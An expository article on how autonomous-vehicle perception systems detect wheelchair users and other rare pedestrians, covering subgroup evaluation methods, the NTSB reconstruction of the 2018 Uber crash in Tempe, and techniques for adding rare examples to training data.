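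The last rows of the table show a change similar to a software update. Liu and colleagues made VDM-OD by adding a module to LION that fills in gaps between lidar points. The average score over all classes rose from 41.5 to 42.6 and the pedestrian score rose by two points, and on that basis they describe the new detector as the best so far. But the stroller score fell by ten points and the wheelchair score fell by about one. The wheelchair drop could easily be noise, but nobody could tell from the average that the stroller score had fallen.

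### Children, skin tone and hidden legs

The best-known subgroup tests of pedestrian detectors concern age and skin tone, and they involve far more people than the tests of mobility aids. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Their annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, leaving out people less than 50 pixels tall or substantially hidden. On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of the children and 26.9% of the adults. They missed 38.6% of the people with dark skin and 31.1% of those with light skin. King's College London publicised the results in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

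A revised version of the paper by Li and colleagues, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirmed only the age gap. It put the gap for children at 20.1 points and the gap for dark skin at 0.4. The original figures already gave reason for doubt, because almost the entire skin-tone gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six averaged 0.2. In the revised version, those two detectors missed slightly fewer people with dark skin than with light skin, in both dry weather and rain. News reports from 2023 still carry the old skin-tone figure.

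The age gap, in contrast, appeared in all eight detectors. It barely changed when Li and colleagues reran the comparison with only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children. The relative gap was larger in the more accurate detectors. In the revised paper, Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a fivefold difference. The weakest detector missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children.

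Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children fill fewer pixels, and detectors tend to miss small figures. Small size would also put wheelchair users at a disadvantage, since they sit at about the height of a standing child, although the chair makes them wider. Li and colleagues couldn't check this because their data had no labels for mobility aids. They list disability among the attributes that future datasets should include.

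Hidden legs may also make people harder to detect. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities, with labels showing which joints were visible. Hiding the lower body raised miss rates more than hiding the head. ALFNet, one of the detectors, had a miss rate about 32 points higher when a person's left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For the left eye, the difference was about 4 points. For Cascade R-CNN, the best detector, the ankle difference was about 9 points.

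A wheelchair frame also hides parts of the legs, so these results may help explain the poor scores for wheelchair users. The comparison is indirect, though, because a pedestrian whose ankle is out of sight is often behind a parked car or another person, which may hide much more than the ankle. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that detectors missed people more often when they were side-on to the car, as most people are when crossing in front of it. They cite one earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and another that found slightly lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light.

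### How to run a subgroup test

To avoid the weaknesses of these experiments, an engineer first has to find enough people in each group. Searching a company's recordings for the word "wheelchair" probably won't find them reliably. *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare objects in driving images, covers eight search methods. Their AP for wheelchairs ranged from 0.2 to 8.7, while the best method for traffic cones reached 52. Someone therefore has to check the search results by hand and look through other recordings too.

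Annotators have to label everyone in the chosen recordings without seeing the detector's output. If the detector itself were used to find the wheelchair users, the sample would contain only people it had already detected, and its detection rate would come out at or near 100%.

The engineer then compares the detector's reports with the labels twice, first ignoring the class and then requiring the right one. This sorts each person into one of three outcomes. The following invented results, for 200 people in each group, show why all three are worth reporting:

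| Group | Found, right class | Found, wrong class | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 184 | 6 | 10 |
| Cane | 30 | 158 | 12 |
| Wheelchair | 120 | 40 | 40 |

If the engineer counts only correctly labelled people as found, the detection rates are 92%, 15% and 60%, and cane users appear to be by far the worst served. If any report in the right place counts, the rates are 95%, 94% and 80%, and wheelchair users have the lowest rate. The detector needs to get better at recognising canes, but it first needs to get better at detecting people in wheelchairs at all.

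Detection rate suits this purpose better than AP, which also depends on false reports. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that a false report can't be assigned to a group because there is no real person behind it. AP can therefore mislead when it is calculated for part of a test set. In the Montréal experiment, YOLOX's AP fell from 56 for fully visible people to 11 for fully hidden ones, while its average recall, a measure of how many people it found, fell only from 80 to 78. AP probably fell so much because the scoring program counted correct reports of visible people as false reports when it scored the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their program to ignore everyone outside the group it was scoring.

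Results also depend heavily on the confidence threshold. ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues accepted every detection and 61% when they required a confidence of at least 0.75. Engineers should test at the threshold the car uses, because a detector that gives a group low confidence scores may find its members at a low threshold but miss them at a higher one.

If the wheelchair users in the sample are further away than the other pedestrians, a gap in detection rates may only reflect distance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues accounted for size by repeating their analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall. For wheelchair users, matching people by their distance from the car makes more sense. Matching by height in pixels would pair a wheelchair user with a standing adult who is further away, and would remove the disadvantage of sitting low, which is part of what the test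 should measure.

The engineer should also check the overlap rule by scoring the same reports with a required overlap of 0.5 and again with 0.3. The difference shows how many apparent misses are cases where the detector found the person but drew the box differently from the label. The test should also include some wheelchair designs that are not in the training data, to measure how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

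### Whether the results apply to robotaxis

The main objection to this evidence is that none of these detectors is used in a robotaxi. They are public research models, several of them years old, and most work from a single camera image. Robotaxis combine data from cameras, lidar and radar, and their makers train the detectors on private recordings that may include far more wheelchair users than any public dataset.

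A car also gets many chances to detect each person. At ten frames a second, it gets ten chances to detect a wheelchair user in one second. If YOLOv5s had an independent 51.3% chance of detecting her in each frame, it would miss her in all ten only about once in 1,300 encounters. But the chances aren't independent. The chair, her posture and the parked car in front of her hardly change within a second, so whatever caused a miss in the first frame may well cause one in the tenth. The real rate of missing her in all ten frames is somewhere between one in 1,300 and one in two, and image-by-image tests can't narrow that range.

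In GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, Jie Zhang argues that the results still apply to carmakers' detection software. She says that carmakers don't release details of this software but usually build it on the same open-source systems that her team tested, so it must have the same biases. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can train a public network design on very different data, and the experiments on wheelchairs suggest that the data matters a great deal. Her team's skin-tone result also changed from one version of the paper to the next, even though the eight detectors were the same.

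The lidar results answer part of the objection better, because they come from real streets and from the kind of sensor most robotaxis carry. They also show a wide gap between detection of pedestrians and of wheelchairs, so lidar alone evidently doesn't solve the problem of recognising a wheelchair. Lidar may still help a car avoid hitting a wheelchair user, because a system with class-agnostic detection can brake for an object it can't classify. The benchmark doesn't measure this ability.

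No robotaxi operator seems to publish detection rates by mobility aid. Girling reports in *Research suggests AV pedestrian detection systems are biased* that Jie Zhang found practically no public information on bias in these systems when she looked before starting her study. The public experiments give good reason to suspect that a detector will do worse on wheelchair users unless its makers have worked to prevent it, but they can't show how large the gap is in any car now on the road. Only the companies can provide that figure. An operator could do so by having annotators label mobility aids in a sample of its recordings and publishing, for each group, the share of encounters in which the car detected the person in time to stop.

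## Tracing how a wrong label leads to a wrong driving decision

A detector's mistake matters only if it changes what the car does. A car may still brake in time for a wheelchair user it has labelled as a cyclist, and a correct label does not guarantee that it will stop. To find out why a car failed to stop, engineers replay its recorded data and check the output of each stage between the sensors and the brakes.

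### Which stage failed

Four faults can put a wheelchair user in danger before planning begins. The detector may miss or misclassify her. The tracking software may split her movement into several short pieces, or confuse her with someone nearby, and get her speed and heading wrong. Or the software may wrongly predict what she will do, for instance that she will wait at the kerb, even though every earlier step was right. Dariu Gavrila, whose research group enabled a self-driving car to predict what pedestrians will do, told Communications of the ACM that locating a road user and classifying that road user are separate steps.

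More labelled pictures of wheelchairs may cure a misclassification, but they won't help if the tracking software keeps losing her behind parked cars.

Engineers can tell the faults apart by replacing one stage's output with the correct answer, rerunning the later stages on the same recording, and checking whether the car now brakes. If correcting the label makes the car brake, the label was the problem. Otherwise, they correct the track as well, and then the prediction. Sometimes any one of several corrections would have prevented the crash, as in the best-documented case.

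### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. An Uber test car hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software at about 71 km/h, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's log and published the sequence of labels and predictions:

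| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
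| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar detected Herzberg when the car was still about 110 metres away, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. Software needs at least two positions, recorded at different times, to work out which way something is moving. Each time the label changed, Uber's software stopped using the earlier positions to predict the object's path, so it in effect treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared, with a position but no direction.

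When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with a "goal", an assumption about what such an object usually does. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software therefore predicted either that Herzberg was standing still or that she was travelling up the road beside the car, and never that she would walk across the road.

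Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so it assigned no goal there even to people it labelled as pedestrians. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. A steady pedestrian label might therefore have saved her, and so might keeping her earlier positions when the label changed.

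The NTSB links the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. The AI Now Institute's *Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019) asks whether the bicycle caused the confusion, and whether the software would have misclassified people in wheelchairs in the same way. Neither question can be answered from the log. The bicycle evidently influenced the label from 2.6 seconds before impact, but that doesn't explain why the label had earlier switched between "vehicle" and "other".

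The software detected the danger too late for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. The software was still predicting 2.5 seconds before impact that she would travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it held back the brakes for another second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the design still did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

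Two other safeguards failed. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

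### What has changed since 2018

Within months, Uber corrected the faults that the log recorded. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a later version that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this version and reported that the software labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely.

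Tracking software now commonly keeps an object's history when the label changes, and holds several possible labels at once. If the software gives a 60% chance that someone is a cyclist and a 40% chance that she is in a wheelchair, the car can leave room for both kinds of movement. The Max Planck Society describes a newer system, similar in principle to a language model, that predicts the paths of all the vehicles at an intersection together. Earlier methods modelled each driver and the relationships between drivers separately. The description is about vehicles, so it doesn't show whether the approach helps with pedestrians, let alone those who move unusually.

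### A wheelchair user who travels backwards

Herzberg was walking across a road in an ordinary way, and the software failed to predict her path because it kept discarding its record of her movement. Jutta Treviranus, a professor of inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, has described a failure involving someone who moves in an unusual way. In a talk at a workshop held by W3C, which sets web standards, she recalled that in 2015 she tested machine learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tried them on a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards.

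The AI Now Institute quotes a fuller version of Treviranus's account, in which the models all "chose to run her over". She was told that they were immature and couldn't yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she came back to test improved models, they "ran her over with greater confidence". A podcast summary, This is HCD's *The Human Starburst*, adds that the second test followed training on additional and even oversampled data. Oversampling repeats rare examples so that they carry more weight in training.

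This is one person's testimony about research models. There seems to be no published experiment behind it that names the models and counts the failures so that other researchers could check them. Some details also vary. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a male friend called Adam who moves in this way, while her conference slides, *AI som inte diskriminerar* (Treviranus, 2019), have the heading "Alice and the unexpected". She may have changed the name to protect her friend's privacy. The 2017 article shows that people misjudge this movement too. Adam travels faster than most pedestrians, looking over his shoulder and weaving a little, and well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his wheelchair at intersections and push him back onto the pavement.

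Others have made the story sound firmer than it is. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), rightly calls it "anecdotal evidence". But DREDF's testimony to Congress the following March, quoted in the Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023), called the tested model "the AV's system". A listener could easily have thought that a self-driving car had failed on the road.

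The retellings also confuse two of the four faults, misclassification and wrong prediction. Moura and DREDF both say the software did not recognise the woman as a person, which matches what Treviranus was told after the first test. For the second test, she presumes that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and therefore predicted that her friend would go the opposite way. If she is right, the improved models may have recognised the wheelchair correctly.

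A calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a model predicts direction only from the way a wheelchair faces, and its training data contains eight wheelchair users, all moving forwards. A standard estimate for small samples, which adds one imaginary case of each kind, gives a probability of 9 in 10 that the next one will also move forwards. After 1,000 wheelchair users, 998 of them moving forwards, the estimate is 999 in 1,002, or 99.7%. The extra data has made the model more accurate for wheelchair users in general, but also more confident in its wrong prediction about the friend. Treviranus (2024) argues more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, that AI is a statistical machine that is good at finding and reproducing whatever is typical.

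A model can use more than the way someone faces, so the AI Now Institute's stronger conclusion, that no amount of additional data can solve the problem, doesn't follow. A person moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in half a second, which is far more than the usual error in a lidar measurement. The model can learn to give this movement more weight if it receives the movement as an input and its training data includes enough people who face one way and travel the other, not just thousands more wheelchair users moving forwards.

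If someone is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the software predicts the opposite direction, after two seconds she will be six metres from her predicted position, well over the width of a traffic lane. The car could plan a path through a gap that she is about to fill.

### Do cars mistake wheelchairs for bicycles?

The argument about labels became public in London when robotaxi trials began. *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people* (Giles, 2026) reports that Uber launched 15 autonomous cars there on 3 September, each with a safety driver. Uber has sold the division that built the Tempe software, so these cars run different software. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, told Giles that "wheelchairs are often mis-categorised as bikes". The article gives no figures or source for this claim.

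No public test seems to report how often a detector labels a wheelchair as a bicycle. In the Montréal experiment, the confusion that stood out was between cane users and plain pedestrians. The Argoverse 2 scores don't show which wrong labels wheelchair users received.

Wilk's claim is still plausible. An occupied manual wheelchair and a bicycle with a rider both have large spoked wheels, thin tubing and a seated person. Some detectors also have no separate class for wheelchairs. But the word "often" needs a count to support it, which an operator could produce from a few hundred labelled encounters.

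The headline's claim that driverless cars don't see disabled people as people has no stronger support. Nonprofit Quarterly uses almost the same words, but it relies on Moura's retelling of the Treviranus story, so the repetition shouldn't count as additional evidence.

If the confusion does happen, the Herzberg log shows why it could be dangerous. Herzberg's bicycle label led the software to predict that she would travel along the road, but she was crossing it. Current tracking software should correct that kind of error quickly once a wheelchair user starts to cross, because it can measure her sideways movement. While she is waiting at the kerb, though, there is no movement to measure, so the prediction depends much more on her label and on which way she seems to be facing. If the software predicts that she will set off along the road, the car may not slow down to let her cross.

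### Braking for an object without naming it

Engineers can make a strong case against these worries because a car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid hitting it. Even if a reclining wheelchair is new to the detector, lidar can directly measure the space the wheelchair and its user take up.

The usual method is an occupancy map. The software divides the area around the car into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. The probability falls when a laser pulse passes through the cell and rises when a pulse bounces back from it. Suppose the software starts at 50% and each returned pulse multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied by 7/3. After three independent returns, the odds are 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. The planning software then keeps the car out of cells that are probably occupied, whatever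 is in them. The software can also compare successive maps to estimate how fast objects are moving, again without a label.

Lidar should detect the presence of most wheelchair users well. Pulses sent out 0.2 degrees apart are 14 centimetres apart at a distance of 40 metres, so a wheelchair user 70 centimetres wide and 1.3 metres tall would reflect up to about 45 of them in every sweep. Even if some pass through the gaps in the frame, plenty would return to show that something is there.

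Researchers test class-agnostic detection by withholding some kinds of object from the training labels and counting how many of them the software still finds. A good result shows that the software can find these objects, but not that the car would respond to them correctly. Uber's software had a label for unknown objects and applied it to Herzberg several times. Each time, the software treated her as stationary and did not treat her as an obstacle unless she was already in the car's path.

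Current systems can measure an unknown object's movement better than that, but past movement is a limited guide to what the object will do next. A wheelchair user waiting to cross and a rubbish bin are both motionless. If the software can't tell them apart, it must either slow the car for every bin or assume that the person will stay where she is. The same applies to a person with a walker who has stopped to rest halfway across. Class-agnostic detection can therefore prevent the car from driving straight into someone, but it often can't make the car slow early and gently in anticipation of her moving.

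Thin and low objects are harder to detect. At 40 metres, a cane two centimetres thick can fit between lidar pulses 14 centimetres apart. Software often separates objects from the road surface by discarding returns close to the ground, which may include those from a footrest or the tip of a cane. Waymo's cars have hit gates and chains despite having lidar, though detection may not have been at fault. A person in a wheelchair is much bulkier than a chain, but how much room the car leaves may depend on whether it detects the parts that stick out.

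Making the software more sensitive leads to unnecessary braking, because steam, spray and drifting plastic bags can produce lidar returns. If a car passes 1,000 harmless unknown objects a day and brakes hard for one in a thousand, a fleet of 4,000 cars makes 4,000 needless emergency stops a day, each of which could cause a rear-end collision. Before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped delaying emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. At higher speeds, the car has to decide whether to brake while it is further from the object and has fewer lidar returns from it.

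Cars that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, gain less from this approach because a neural network has to estimate from the images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. It can use how nearby objects shift between frames as the car moves, which works for any shape. But it learned to make these estimates from examples, so an unfamiliar wheelchair may be harder to locate as well as to identify. The car can still save recordings of unknown objects for engineers to use in training.

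### When there is no label to inspect

The NTSB could reconstruct Herzberg's last seconds because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. An end-to-end model may produce neither. After a similar crash, investigators might have only the sensor recordings and the path the car chose, and could not tell which of the four faults had occurred. Wilk's claim may not apply to such a system, because the model may never label a wheelchair. Wayve, which received one of the first two private hire licences for the London trials, builds its software end to end.

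The design removes one cause of the Tempe crash, because a network that never assigns labels can't lose the record of someone's movement when a label changes. The network can also respond to details that a short list of classes leaves out, such as the way a wheelchair user leans before setting off. But most of the human driving it learns from is around people who move in typical ways. The statistical problem that Treviranus describes could therefore reappear in the car's steering and braking, with no separate prediction to examine.

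Engineers can still test such a model by changing one thing at a time. They can take a simulated crossing, replace a walking adult with someone moving backwards in a wheelchair at the same speed, and compare when the car starts to brake. If the car starts braking 2.4 seconds before reaching the walking adult but only 1.6 seconds before the wheelchair user, they have found a dangerous difference, but they don't yet know what causes it.

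To look for the cause, engineers can add an output that draws boxes or an occupancy map from the network's internal signals. They can also train a small separate program, called a probe, to identify wheelchair users from those signals. If the probe fails, the network may not be picking up the wheelchair at all. If it succeeds, the information is in the network, but the part that controls the brakes may not be using it. Engineers can check whether it is by altering the signals the probe relies on and seeing whether the car brakes differently.

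## Adding rare pedestrians to the training data

When tests show that a detector misses wheelchair users, the obvious remedy is to train it on more examples of them. A robotaxi company will probably search its own recordings first, since its cars pass wheelchair users every day. If it finds too few examples, or they look too much alike, its engineers can give them more weight in training, create artificial ones, use models trained on web images, or pay people who use mobility aids to take part in recordings. Published tests of these methods mostly report better scores for rare classes, but very few give a separate score for wheelchair users.

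### Searching the fleet's recordings

A fleet records far more than a company can afford to label. Fleet mining means searching those recordings for the small part worth labelling. Some of the search can happen on the car, where a trigger saves the sensor data from the seconds around an event, such as hard braking or an object whose classification keeps changing. Once recordings reach the company's servers, engineers can search them by text, with a phrase like "person in a wheelchair", or by example, with a picture of one.

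Two teams at Waymo have described how they do this. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of 6.39 million miles of driving for rare situations, using fixed rules and an AI model that can interpret images. The search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then discarded about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. The team sorted the results into 11 groups, including pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones, but had no group for mobility aids.

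Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) describe the whole process, from finding rare objects to retraining the detector, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They first train a detector on a small set of fully labelled recordings and run it on a much larger unlabelled set. For each object it detects, they save the list of numbers that represents the object inside the network. Similar objects have similar lists. A second network estimates p, the density of objects with similar lists, and the object's rareness score is −log p. With natural logarithms, an object whose p is a thousand times lower scores 6.9 points higher.

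Annotators label each of the highest-scoring objects throughout its recording, until the labelling budget runs out. An auto-labeller, a powerful detector that runs on the company's servers instead of in the car, labels everything else. The team then retrains the original detector on all these labels. Hand-labelling only about 3% of the remaining data brought large gains. Jiang and colleagues report a 30.97% improvement on rare objects over the usual method, which leaves all the new data to the auto-labeller.

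That figure is weak evidence about wheelchair users in particular. According to *VLMine* (2024), which reuses the same test, the "rare" cases are unusually large vehicles and unusually short pedestrians. Wheelchair users would probably count as short pedestrians, but so would most children, and the result doesn't separate the two groups.

The hand labels matter because auto-labels are worst for the objects the search is meant to find. A detector trained with auto-labels did about as well on common vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels, but on large vehicles its average precision (AP) was 43.59, compared with 60.18 for the detector trained on human labels. If an auto-labeller misses reclining wheelchairs, a detector trained on its labels will probably miss them too.

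### People the search never finds

Jiang and colleagues can only score objects their detector has found, and Xu and colleagues' rules rely on labels from Waymo's own detection and tracking software. Searches like these miss the people the detector misses, who are the ones most needed in the training data. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 wheelchair users and the detector never finds 50 of them, most of whom are reclining. The search can draw only on the other 950, so retraining may make the detector better at finding people who sit upright but no better at finding people who recline.

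Pedestrians the detector misses at first can still be added to the training data, because an encounter lasts several seconds and the detector may find them later. If it misses a woman at 40 metres but finds her at 15, annotators can follow her back through the recording and label the earlier frames too. Those frames are especially useful for training because the detector got them wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tried a second score, which catches some of the people a single detector misses. They trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting weights and scored each object by the variance in their confidence, counting a miss as zero. If one detector is 0.8 confident that a pedestrian is there and the other four miss her, the variance is 0.10. If all five are 0.8 confident, the variance is zero and she counts as familiar in the search. A pedestrian all five miss gets no score,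 and detectors trained on the same recordings are likely to miss many of the same people.

This second search also discards objects that are more than 50 metres away or have 200 or fewer lidar points. Jiang and colleagues regard these objects as hard rather than rare, because the sensors pick up too little of them for extra examples to help. That rule may be too strict for wheelchair users. With lidar pulses 0.2 degrees apart, a wheelchair user returns about 45 points at 40 metres and reaches 200 only at about 19 metres, when a car travelling at 40 km/h is already too close to stop gently. A denser lidar would record 200 points from farther away.

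Other searches don't depend on the detector noticing the pedestrian. A trigger can save a clip whenever lidar shows something solid in the road but the detector reports nothing there, or whenever a human driver brakes for no reason the software can identify. *VLMine* uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text, to describe each image. A language model then reduces the description to keywords, and uncommon keywords mark the image as worth labelling. But a description of a busy street may leave out a small wheelchair in the background, and text and image searches did poorly on wheelchairs in the SearchAD benchmark.

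A search can return many wrong clips and still be useful. If it returns 5,000 clips and one in ten shows a wheelchair user, someone who spends ten seconds on each can pick out all 500 in about 14 hours. Clips that the search misses are a bigger problem, because nobody will look at them. To estimate how many it misses, annotators have to check encounters chosen at random. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, they would need to check 10,000 encounters to find about 20 wheelchair users. If the search had missed eight of those 20, the true share it misses would probably be between 20% and 60%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to establish that the search has a serious gap.

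### Making rare examples count for more

Once annotators have labelled the examples, engineers can increase their influence on training without collecting more data. They can oversample wheelchair users or use reweighting, which multiplies the penalty for errors on them. If one labelled pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a weight of 50 raises wheelchair users' share of the total weight from 0.1% to nearly 5%.

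The extra weight also makes the network favour the rare class in doubtful cases. Suppose an object has a 5% chance of being a wheelchair and a 95% chance of being a stroller. If the penalty is 50 points for mislabelling a wheelchair and one point for mislabelling a stroller, the expected penalty is 2.5 points for calling the object a stroller and 0.95 for calling it a wheelchair. The network will learn to call such objects wheelchairs, and will be wrong 19 times out of 20. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) says that reweighting and resampling have had limited success, often at the expense of common classes.

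Both methods are also limited by the examples the team already has, as Vo and colleagues point out. If 500 labelled boxes show 30 people, repeating each box 50 times gives the network 25,000 boxes but still only 30 people. The network may learn to recognise their chairs and clothes.

### Artificial wheelchair users

Artificial examples can add designs and settings that the fleet has not recorded. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paints new objects into real street scenes. A vision-language model describes a particular type of object and its typical dimensions. An image generator paints that object into a camera picture, and a vision-language model checks that it is the right type, has a plausible size and position, and has no visible flaws. Another program estimates the object's depth and converts it into the points that the car's lidar would have recorded. The last check rejects objects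 whose length, width or height differs from the expected value by more than 50%.

On nuScenes, roughly a quarter of 550,000 painted objects failed at least one check. Lee and colleagues added the rest to the training scenes for a detector that uses both cameras and lidar. In the version with the best overall score, AP rose from 54.0 to 60.3 for bicycles, from 69.9 to 72.3 for motorcycles and from 28.4 to 31.3 for construction vehicles. The checks were worthwhile, because a lidar-only detector trained on unchecked painted objects did slightly worse than one trained on scenes with real objects copied in from other scenes.

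Lee and colleagues didn't paint in any pedestrians or wheelchair users, so it is unknown whether the method would improve their detection. It could in principle produce hundreds of wheelchair designs, but its checks might remove the most useful ones. For example, the checking model may well judge it implausible for a person to be lying almost flat in a reclining chair in the middle of a road. The benefit would also be difficult to measure. Lee and colleagues left emergency vehicles out of their evaluation because the recordings reserved for it contained only one, and a test of painted wheelchairs could easily have too few real examples as well.

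A simulator can generate whole scenes, including movement, and label them exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their simulated pedestrians helped a detector to work on real images. They started with a detector trained on the COCO photographs and gave it further training on simulated images, real images or both:

| Further training | Wheelchair users | People without an aid | Riders |
|---|---|---|---|
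| None | 22.5 | 48.8 | 13.3 |
| Simulated images | 5.1 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Real images | 28.2 | 39.0 | 17.6 |
| Both | 30.3 | 38.5 | 9.5 |

Training on simulated images alone ruined the detector's performance on every kind of road user. The detector had apparently adapted to the look of the simulator and lost much of what it had learned from photographs. The original detector's results, in the first row, are only a rough comparison because it didn't have to distinguish wheelchair users from other people.

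Zhang and colleagues raised the wheelchair score by 2.1 points by adding simulated images to real ones. The gain was only 0.6 points when they started from a detector trained on street scenes. They had 383 real images, apparently for both training and testing, so either gain could be due to chance. The score for riders fell by eight points in the first experiment. Their pictures of errors include bicycles that the detector labelled as wheelchairs, so adding a wheelchair class can cause new mistakes about cyclists, though they don't count these mistakes.

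Simulation is therefore a supplement to real recordings, at least with graphics of that quality. Image generators have improved a lot since 2021, and repeating the experiment with their output might well give a better result.

### Borrowing from models trained on web images

Some models are trained on billions of web images, which contain far more wheelchairs than any driving dataset. Yang and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, use one such model, OWLv2, which draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names. Their system, FOMO-3D, locates each object by combining these boxes with lidar data and with distances that another model estimates from the camera images.

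Vo and colleagues use a web-trained model only during training, for a detector that relies on cameras alone. They cut each labelled object out of the camera images, and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, rates how well the cut-out fits each class name. Their detector, SemLT3D, learns to produce similar ratings. Both teams tested on nuScenes, with its classes grouped by how common they are:

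| Detector | Common classes | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector with cameras and lidar | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| FOMO-3D | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Camera-only detector that SemLT3D builds on | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |

FOMO-3D improved the rare classes without making the common ones worse. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, the score for rare classes fell to 12.2 and the score for common classes hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the gain came from OWLv2's training on web images. SemLT3D nearly doubled the score for rare classes, from a very low base, but lost 2.4 points on common ones.

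For children, FOMO-3D scored 29.8 and the earlier detector scored 8.8. When any pedestrian label counted as correct for a child, the scores were 59.2 and 16.2, so FOMO-3D was better at finding children as well as labelling them. Neither team gives a score for wheelchair users. Yang and colleagues used "a wheelchair" as a prompt but put the results in the same class as those for "a scooter".

FOMO-3D is also far too slow to run in a car. OWLv2 takes 0.83 seconds for each square section of an image, and the distance model takes 1.59 seconds per image. With six cameras and two sections per image, processing one image from each camera in sequence would take about 20 seconds. Yang and colleagues suggest using the system to label recordings instead. That could help with fleet mining, because a model trained on web images may find wheelchair users whom the car's own detector missed. SemLT3D could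 run in a car more easily, since it is only about 9% slower than the detector it builds on.

### More driving data and larger models

A company that records enough driving might hope to capture enough rare pedestrians without seeking them out. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Waymo with 169,000 hours of driving from more than ten US cities. If a car met one wheelchair user every 12 hours, those recordings would contain about 14,000 encounters with wheelchair users. nuScenes may contain only a few dozen.

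The team trained models of several sizes on up to 50 million short clips, most of them labelled automatically, and then on 600,000 clips labelled by people. On an internal benchmark of "rare and hard cases", the largest model, with 483 million weights, had an error rate 25% lower than a model with 96 million. If the smaller model missed 20 people in every 100, for example, the larger one would miss 15.

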